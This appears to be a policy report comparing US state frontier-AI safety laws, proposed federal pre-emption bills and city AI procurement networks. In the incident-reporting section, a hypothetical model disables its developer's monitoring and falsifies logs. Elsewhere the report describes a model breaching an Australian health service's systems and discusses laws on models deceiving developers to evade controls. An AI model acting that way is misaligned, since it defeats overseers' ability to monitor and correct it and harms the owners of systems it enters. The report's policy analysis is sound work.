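He then asked a group of experts for a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In their June 2025 report, the experts recalled that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. AI developers also know more than anyone else about the dangers of their products, so the experts wanted them to disclose their risk assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.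 A month later Wiener amended a new bill, SB 53, to follow the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

The legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version had required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* explains that this date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those in which someone is hurt. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. The experts had advised against thresholds based on company size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. Anthropic supported the final bill, while several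 technology trade groups opposed it or asked for further changes.

New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* shows that this version closely resembled SB 1047. The bill prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

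Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. In a memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law. It removed the deployment ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

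Illinois moved fastest. On 11 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments to a bill that had been idle for over a year. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The bill's sponsors included the House's Democratic speaker and Republican leader. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

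### What the three laws require

All three laws require large developers to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

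The comparison below is based on the statutory texts of *SB 53* (from the legislative tracker GovBuddy), *S. 8828* (from the New York State Senate) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (from the Illinois General Assembly).

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
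| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Ten topics, with a yearly review | Same topics, described "in detail" | Same topics as California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
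| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The ten topics include how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and manages the models that only its own staff use. But the laws set few standards for what companies write about them. One company might promise in its framework to hire outside testers before every release, while another promises only to consider it. If both release a model without outside tests, the attorney general can sue the first for breaking its promise but probably not the second. The company that promises more therefore runs the greater legal risk, which gives every developer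 a reason to write vaguely. New York's requirement for detail may help a little.

Illinois's audits address part of this problem. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and reports on whether the company has followed its framework and the law's other transparency rules. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* overstates what the audits cover by describing them as independent inspections of AI systems. Because the auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, a company with a dangerous model and a weak framework could still pass.

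The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that just qualifies as large, whereas the British draft bill to ban superintelligence would allow fines of up to 10% of revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but in all three states the main penalty clause applies only to large developers.

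California and Illinois also stop their cities from making their own rules in this area. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### Reporting one incident in three states

A hypothetical large developer operates in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that a model working on virus research has been switching off the company's monitoring software and falsifying logs to hide it. Nobody was testing for this behaviour, and nobody has been hurt. The engineers conclude that the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which makes it a critical safety incident under all three laws.

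The company must report by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March to the new office in New York and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. Its deadline for reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services is 16 March. Each state requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and the states' reporting forms must also include a question about whether the model was in internal use. The company would probably write one report and send it to all three states on Thursday, so California might receive it 12 days earlier than its own law requires.

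If the engineers find on Tuesday that the model has helped someone outside the company obtain a lethal virus, there is an imminent risk of death. The company must then alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, and it must still report to the three states.

The laws also start the reporting deadline at different points. In New York and Illinois, it runs from when the company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and in California from when the company discovers the incident. A company that spent ten days examining suspicious logs before reaching a conclusion might therefore be late in New York and on time in California.

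State officials may pass the reports to the federal government, so a report could in principle reach the people who run the incident channel with China. But none of the laws requires officials to do this, or requires companies to warn foreign governments. The laws do define what counts as a reportable incident, which the US and Chinese governments had not done publicly by mid-November 2026.

### What New York and Illinois copied

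New York's amended law repeats California's definitions almost word for word and lists the same ten framework topics in the same order. An uncorrected cross-reference is even better evidence of copying. SB 53 keeps companies' reports on the internal use of their models out of the public records, citing the section that requires those reports. New York's drafters moved the requirement to another section but did not update California's cross-reference, so their clause points to a section with no such requirement.

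Illinois took text from both California and New York. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's, including monthly updates for an employee who reports anonymously and quarterly briefings for directors. The 72-hour deadline, the $3 million fine and a registration form naming a privately held developer's main owners come from New York. Illinois also repeated a drafting slip from New York's law. Both laws penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but they define only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer".

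Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The Illinois Senate Republicans' statement *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled on those of California and New York. Dougherty (2026) reports that the Illinois law's supporters wanted a state-led national standard and estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market.

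The timing and the text clearly show that SB 53 shaped both later laws. But New York had already taken up the subject, passing a frontier bill before California did. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found in July 2025 that three state bills on frontier models already shared a core set of policies. California mainly changed the content of New York's law. The amendment added a requirement for public reports on each new model and removed the deployment ban and most of the fines. Anyone who preferred the original RAISE Act would see this as the spread of a weaker rule.

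But Hochul might have vetoed that stronger version, so SB 53 may have helped New York get a law at all. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, had predicted that Newsom's signature would give her political cover to sign. It also noted that matching laws would help the states answer complaints about a "patchwork", a common argument for federal pre-emption.

Illinois legislators had other frontier AI bills to choose from, including one that repeats several of SB 53's opening findings almost exactly. The state might have passed a law without California's example, but it probably wouldn't have done so in 16 days and almost unanimously. Legislators could use a text that a leading developer had endorsed and two other governors had signed.

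Copying explains the spread of California's law to New York and Illinois better than learning does, because the two states had no results to learn from. When Illinois voted, SB 53 had been in force for less than five months, and California had not yet published any findings on how it was working. The threat of federal pre-emption probably added some pressure. Trump's executive order against state AI laws came at least eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and states with matching rules were harder to accuse of creating a patchwork.

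Lawyers disagree about how well the three states' laws match. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, because developers will sell the same models in those states and everywhere else. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as another piece of an "emerging patchwork". The first view better fits what the laws say about definitions and frameworks. A company can write one framework for all three states, but it must follow different rules on audits, registration and incident reports.

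### What California took from Seoul and Brussels

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess and limit severe risks from their models. California's SB 53 makes much the same promise a legal duty. Its findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as industry best practice, but that some of their reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would formalise what it and many other companies already did.

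SB 53 clearly builds on company practice, but it is harder to establish that it draws on the pledges companies made at the Seoul summit. Neither the law nor the Assembly committee's analysis mentions the summit, and Anthropic had published its first framework the year before the summit. The pledges may have made frameworks common enough for legislators to treat them as normal. If so, soft law helped lead to a binding rule, though the drafters could also have worked directly from the companies' documents.

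The EU's influence is better documented, at least in general terms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named the AI Act as one of three inspirations for SB 53, along with SB 1047 and the experts' report. But California did not adopt the Act's threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, while SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, the same as SB 1047.

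There is less evidence that SB 53 drew on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Like SB 53, the code asks for a safety framework and reports on individual models. The EU published the final version in July 2025, the month Wiener rewrote SB 53, although drafts had been public for months. The committee did not mention the code, and both features were already company practice.

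The clearest link to the code is in an Illinois bill that did not become the state's frontier law. According to the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the bill would have let developers meet one of its main requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The law that Pritzker signed accepts equivalent federal rules but has no provision for European ones.

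### The first year in California

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but the public knows very little about how it has worked. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous totals, but only from 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53, which could mean that companies are complying, that nobody has found a violation, or that the state is still setting up its procedures.

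Published frameworks are also weak evidence that SB 53 has changed companies' conduct (level 4). Anthropic told legislators in 2025 that it already had a framework and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches, so these companies would probably have frameworks on their websites in 2026 even without SB 53. The law may matter more when a company wants to weaken its framework. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it has been weakened.

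*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California should strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Two of the co-authors have close ties to the law. Cuéllar helped lead the experts' group whose report SB 53 relies on and now works for Anthropic, and another co-author has joined the office that receives the incident reports.

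California's law can leave serious incidents unreported. On the public facts, OpenAI probably did not have to report its model's breach of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, which Australia's government would presumably call serious. Nobody reported a death or injury, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach to California only if the model had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

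The gap results largely from how legislators defined an incident. They could have required companies to report any unauthorised access by a model to someone else's systems, even if it hurt no one. A 2026 comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, cited in the literature review of *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), identified related weaknesses. Companies have no duty to report near misses, and several connected incidents do not count together if each is too small to report on its own. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws have the same gaps.

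A narrow definition can keep a small state office from being overwhelmed by reports of minor failures. It also limits how much sensitive information the state holds, which trade groups had warned hackers or foreign governments might steal. But a system meant to give early warning is of limited use if companies report mainly after people have died. The EU has had trouble with its own reporting duty. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and had not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. The institute suspects this was partly due to uncertainty about what the duty covers.

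### Reach beyond the United States

Newsom said he wanted California to shape AI policy "beyond our borders". A state law could do that if companies applied one policy to their models everywhere, or if foreign governments copied its text.

The first is plausible for the public parts of SB 53. A developer must publish its framework and model reports on its website, where officials in other countries can read them. The framework also covers the developer's frontier models wherever their users live. If the law makes a company test a model more carefully before release, every country that uses the model benefits.

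Whether companies will behave the same way everywhere is disputed. Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides of the debate in the EU context. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model in every market while providing full documentation in Europe and minimal documentation elsewhere. The other replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

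Both arguments fit SB 53. A safeguard that a company builds into a model will probably reach foreign users, because removing it for them takes extra work. Confidential information is easier to keep local, and only California, not foreign governments, receives the incident reports and the summaries of risks from models in internal use. But no one has compared what developers did abroad before and after SB 53. The biggest companies already had frameworks before the law, so even a uniform global policy might not be a result of it.

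The laws can also apply to some foreign developers. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a large Chinese developer with users in New York could fall under it if its model passes the computing threshold. Collecting a fine would be difficult if the company had no office or money in the United States. The company could also withdraw from New York and keep building the same model in China.

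There is little evidence of the second route. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 "middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets or regulators. The sample includes the EU, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of all provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

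No foreign government is known to have enacted a version of SB 53. Schwab and colleagues found almost no binding rules of the kind SB 53 places on companies that build frontier models. Most duties fell on those who use or sell AI systems, often under older laws on other subjects. The clearest foreign use of SB 53's text so far is academic. Schwab and colleagues, most of them at a British research programme, borrowed its 10²⁶ threshold to decide which countries have a frontier developer. By that measure France and Canada have none, because Mistral and Cohere train smaller models.

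Their data run only to 30 July 2026, ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, and many legislatures need longer than that to draft a bill. Even with more time, California's text may suit few of them. The law depends on a state's power over companies with offices, staff and assets within its reach, but most middle powers must deal with developers based elsewhere. They also have an older model in the EU's AI Act, which has already influenced bills in Brazil, Morocco and Peru. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's rules and company policies up to June 2026, finds broad agreement on the outlines of frontier regulation but continuing disagreement over definitions and scope.

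Incident reporting may be the part of SB 53 most worth copying, since it is the only benefit a foreign government cannot get from a company's website. Australia would have learned nothing about the June 2026 breach from the law. To be sure of a warning next time, it would need its own reporting duty or an agreement with a government that has one.

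## Congress and the attempt to replace state AI laws

A foreign government that wants to learn about American AI incidents would ordinarily ask the federal government, not California's. But Congress has not passed a law requiring AI companies to report incidents to the federal government. In 2026 its members drafted several such bills, and Anthropic drafted another. All of them would override at least some state laws, so they could give other countries a single American partner but also end state rules that already bind developers.

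### How Congress can override a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can list what states may no longer do, which lawyers call express pre-emption. If it lists nothing, courts can still set a state law aside, for example when a company cannot obey both laws.

A federal rule's effect on state AI laws depends largely on whether it is a floor or a ceiling. If Congress gives AI companies 72 hours to report an incident, a state can still demand a report within 24 hours if the federal rule is a floor, but the state's shorter deadline is void if the rule is a ceiling. Congress can also try to stop states from regulating without setting a federal rule.

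### A moratorium, a defence bill and an executive order

In its first attempt to replace state AI laws, Congress offered the states almost nothing in exchange. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to press states to comply, much as Congress had once used highway money to get them to raise the drinking age. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

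Supporters tried again that autumn. In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Republican leaders considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill. Members of Congress objected to both that plan and a proposed executive order (Rep. Matsui's office, *Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order*, 2025). Congress passed the defence bill without a moratorium, but Trump signed the order on 11 December, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

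EPIC, a privacy group that asked Colorado for stronger rules, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents, who can direct federal officials but cannot repeal a state statute. Its claim about agencies is harder to judge, because courts have let some agencies override state law, but only by using powers that Congress gave them. Congress has passed no general AI safety law that grants such a power.

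In the best-known lawsuit, the federal government joined xAI against Colorado. Colorado then replaced the challenged law, so the case is unlikely to settle how far states may go in regulating AI. The government does not appear to have sued over the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. The executive order may have frightened some legislators, but those three laws are still in place. Only Congress can remove them quickly.

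The White House has also told Congress which powers over AI it thinks states should have. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House would let states keep general laws against fraud, protect children, decide where data centres go and choose how their own agencies use AI. It would not let them regulate the development of AI, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security.

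### Four proposals in 2026

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later spoke at the IPU's webinar, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the same threshold as the state laws. These developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. Organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would audit them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

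The draft would have displaced more than the frontier laws. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, also lists a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. Politicians from both parties opposed pre-emption. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to take it out.

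The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its pre-emption of state laws. They introduced the draft's frontier provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors, two from each party. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the new version, according to an announcement on Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases.

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar wanted AI developers to owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators had not settled who would run safety tests.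 In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own AI safety principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October, after the company circulated it in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic had supported SB 53 in California, so this was not simply a company opposing regulation. The company conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

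| Proposal | Checks on developers | State laws it would override | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Published frameworks; audits by licensed organisations | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Discussion draft; the sponsors turned its frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The same, plus federal orders to stop a dangerous model | Rules for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | In House committees; Trahan is updating it |
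| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care; government can block a release, subject to a challenge in federal court | State AI laws, with the details still private | No text published by mid-September |
| Anthropic draft (October) | Evaluators need no licence; government must prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before blocking a model | Some state laws | Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause on state laws |

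Only the FRONTIER Act had reached level 2, a formal proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is now more likely. Trahan could reintroduce her bill, but Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework instead of her deal with Obernolte.

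### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give larger companies more duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Companies would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit if, over the previous three years, they had earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The heaviest duties would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

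Companies in the top group would have to hire a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate. Auditors under the Illinois law check only whether a company kept its own promises. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer protect itself by promising very little.

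The verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In a hypothetical example, a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, so the expected loss is $1 billion. If the expected benefits are $5 billion, the model could pass, even though the people who would suffer the damage may get few of the benefits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that companies would make this calculation themselves before a release and would have a strong incentive to approve the release. A verifier could disagree later, but the model might already be on sale.

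There may also be too few verifiers. Verification would become compulsory only a year after the department had licensed a verifier with room for a client. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) notes in a separate list of principles that no independent private market for such checks exists yet, and it wants the government to do them until one does.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, including one that a company uses only internally, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. A company that ignored an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for ten years. The secretary would not have to convince a court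 first, whereas the government would under Anthropic's draft. In return, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the same ground.

### What the sponsors took from the states

This text clearly borrows from the state laws. The clause on models that deceive their developers follows California's closely, down to the exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The 72-hour deadline, which starts from a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, matches New York's and Illinois's, as does the registration form naming a company's main owners. As in Illinois, companies would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit. The shared threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is weaker evidence of borrowing, because everyone working on the subject knew the figure.

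| Duty | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content of safety frameworks | Fixed topics, few standards | Similar topics, with federal minimum requirements |
| Yearly audit of compliance | Illinois only | Yes |
| Check on whether precautions are adequate | None | At least every six months, for the largest companies |
| Loss of control over a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
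| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |

Trahan and Obernolte acknowledge the connection, though they don't quite describe it as borrowing. Trahan's office wrote that the June draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, and Roll Call found that in the draft this amounted to pre-empting them. According to the summary of the July bill, its pre-emption clause is "aimed at" the same laws. If Congress passed the bill, much of SB 53 would become national law and lose its force as California law.

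The broader definition of an incident could matter abroad. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report its model's breach of the Australian health statistics service if the breach counted as a "loss of control", a term the bill does not define.

### What the states would lose

The clause would replace state law on only three subjects, so the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive. States could still regulate companies that merely use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. State attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and sue companies that break the federal rules.

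The pre-emption clause in the July text would take effect immediately, but most of the federal duties would start later. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, state reporting rules would lose their force that day. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and companies would have until March 2028 to publish frameworks. According to statements collected by Capitol Releases, some supporters have asked the sponsors to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready.

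Technology companies often argue that laws forcing them to publish information violate their freedom of speech. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, warns that a court might strike down the federal transparency rules on this ground but leave the pre-emption of state laws in place. This could make the gap permanent, because neither level of government could then require companies to disclose their safety plans. The post proposes adding a sentence to the bill that makes the pre-emption depend on the federal duties.

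The clause is also broader than the federal duties meant to replace state laws. It would stop states from requiring any developer to report safety incidents, but the federal reporting duty would apply only to developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations. A company with a smaller model specialised in virus design would therefore not have to report incidents to anyone, unless another law required it. Newsom had worried about such models when he vetoed SB 1047. The under secretary could not correct this, because the bill would let that official raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

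These drafting defects are serious, but most would be easy to fix. The missing end date, however, is deliberate. ARI complains that it would restrict states permanently. The June draft would have overridden more state laws, but only for three years, so a state that cares mainly about future risks might reasonably prefer that draft.

### Did the states force Congress to act?

On one reading, state legislators pushed Congress into regulating and gave it a text that other politicians had already accepted. Zweifel-Keegan thought it was probably no coincidence that the June draft came so soon after Illinois passed its bill, and noted that the draft expanded Illinois's main innovation, outside audits.

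The dates show that this can be only partly true. The Illinois House voted on 27 May, eight days before the 269-page draft appeared, which was too little time to write it. Roll Call described the draft as long expected. Illinois may have hastened its release or influenced the section on audits, but California and New York, whose laws were months older, are more likely sources for the rest.

The House passed its moratorium four months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the frontier laws did not start the campaign for pre-emption. State laws can also be read as having given companies an argument for a single, weaker rule, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations". But the FRONTIER Act would not be weaker at first, because it goes further than any of the three state laws on audits,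 incidents and fines. It could become weaker later if the risks grew and Congress failed to update it while states were forbidden to act.

In 2025, supporters of pre-emption asked Congress to set state AI laws aside, offered almost nothing in return, and lost by 98 votes. In 2026 they were offering audits and emergency powers. Jung argues that pre-emption cannot pass without a bipartisan compromise, and the state laws gave Democrats something to bargain with.

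Stronger models may have pushed Congress in the same direction anyway. Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models in the week the June draft came out, and he had no wish to please state legislators. The states therefore probably shaped the wording of the federal proposals, but it is less certain that Congress would have ignored the subject without them.

### Conflicting rules and testing grounds

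Opponents of leaving AI regulation to the states object partly to the cost. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute article on Cantwell's principles, that experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork of state laws to be costly, confusing and self-defeating. Companies pay lawyers to compare laws, and engineers may spend time on paperwork that doesn't improve safety.

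This argument is weaker than it sounds for frontier models, because the three state laws largely match and a developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. It would be stronger if a dozen states required different audits, or if one state required what another prohibited.

Defenders of state laws reply that states can try out rules before Congress imposes them on everyone. CSIS found some support for this when it compared state bills. The strictest bills failed, while modest ones that followed industry practice became law and could serve as a federal blueprint. These outcomes show which rules legislators will pass, but not whether those rules prevent accidents. None of the three frontier laws has produced published results yet.

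Because the state laws have not yet produced results, replacing them now would end the experiment before anyone could learn from it. But waiting for a catastrophe to reveal which state chose badly would be a poor way to learn, since the victims might live elsewhere. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would avoid much of this dilemma. ARI's president, Brad Carson, complained that the June draft would instead turn the existing floor into a ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it unless Congress narrowed the pre-emption and strengthened the federal powers.

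### What a national law could add abroad

Under a national law, every frontier developer covered by the bill would report incidents to the new under secretary instead of to three state governments. The under secretary would work for the federal government, which already talks to China and Australia. The incident channel between the United States and China would be more useful if American officials heard about incidents within 72 hours, because they could then warn their Chinese counterparts.

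The FRONTIER Act as introduced does not provide for such warnings. Its reporting section lets state attorneys general obtain reports but does not mention foreign governments, and it limits access to personnel with a specific need to know. Officials might still send a general warning abroad, but they would have a stronger legal basis for sharing a company's confidential report if a law expressly allowed it and set rules to protect trade secrets and security details.

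An exchange of reports would also need compatible definitions. The Institute for Law & AI found that the EU's reporting duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. If American law required reports of a harmless loss of control and European law did not, the US would have reports to share for which the EU had no equivalent. Smith expects the new Congress to bring closer ties with Europe, which might make the definitions easier to align.

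The June draft would also have written CAISI into law and had its director oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI currently exists at the Commerce Department's discretion, so the next commerce secretary could close it. Foreign testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would have more reason to build joint procedures with CAISI if it were established in law.

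Emergency orders could give American promises some force. If a foreign government warned that an American model was about to disable its hospitals, the Commerce Secretary could order the company to stop it. The bill's definition of a catastrophe does not require the victims to be in the United States, but the Australian breach would have been far too small to qualify.

Congress could secure these benefits by creating the office, the reporting duty and the emergency power while leaving state laws in force. Developers would then send the federal office much the same report they send the states. The White House's point about foreign policy is a good reason for a federal law, but it would justify pre-emption only if state rules obstructed an international agreement, and the United States has not yet made one on AI safety.

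## City networks and their rules for buying AI

California and Illinois have stopped their cities from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Congress may soon restrict the states too. But cities can still set terms for the AI they buy, and refuse to sign a contract until the seller accepts them. Since 2018, cities have formed networks to share these terms and to tell residents which algorithms their city uses.

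The networks' own agreements are soft law. Their model contract clauses become binding rules (level 3) only when a city and a supplier sign a contract that contains them.

### Who belongs and what they promise

Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights in November 2018. *Twenty-six cities sign up to protect digital rights* (Andrews, 2019) reports that the coalition had 26 members by April 2019 and hoped to reach 100 within 100 days. UN-Habitat's *45 cities to endorse digital rights* later gave a count well short of 100.

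Members of the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights endorse the five principles and declaration in its *Our Principles & Declaration*, which criticises "black box" algorithms that make unaccountable decisions. To join, a city must also show that it is developing policies to protect digital rights, according to Global Cities Hub's *Cities Coalition for Digital Rights*. The organisers drafted the *CC4DR City-Members' Commitment Package* (2023) to help members make concrete commitments, which suggests that they thought endorsing principles was not enough. The coalition's projects include a Global Observatory of Urban AI, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cities Coalition for Digital Rights* (2021), which may help cities learn from each other but doesn't oblige them to do anything.

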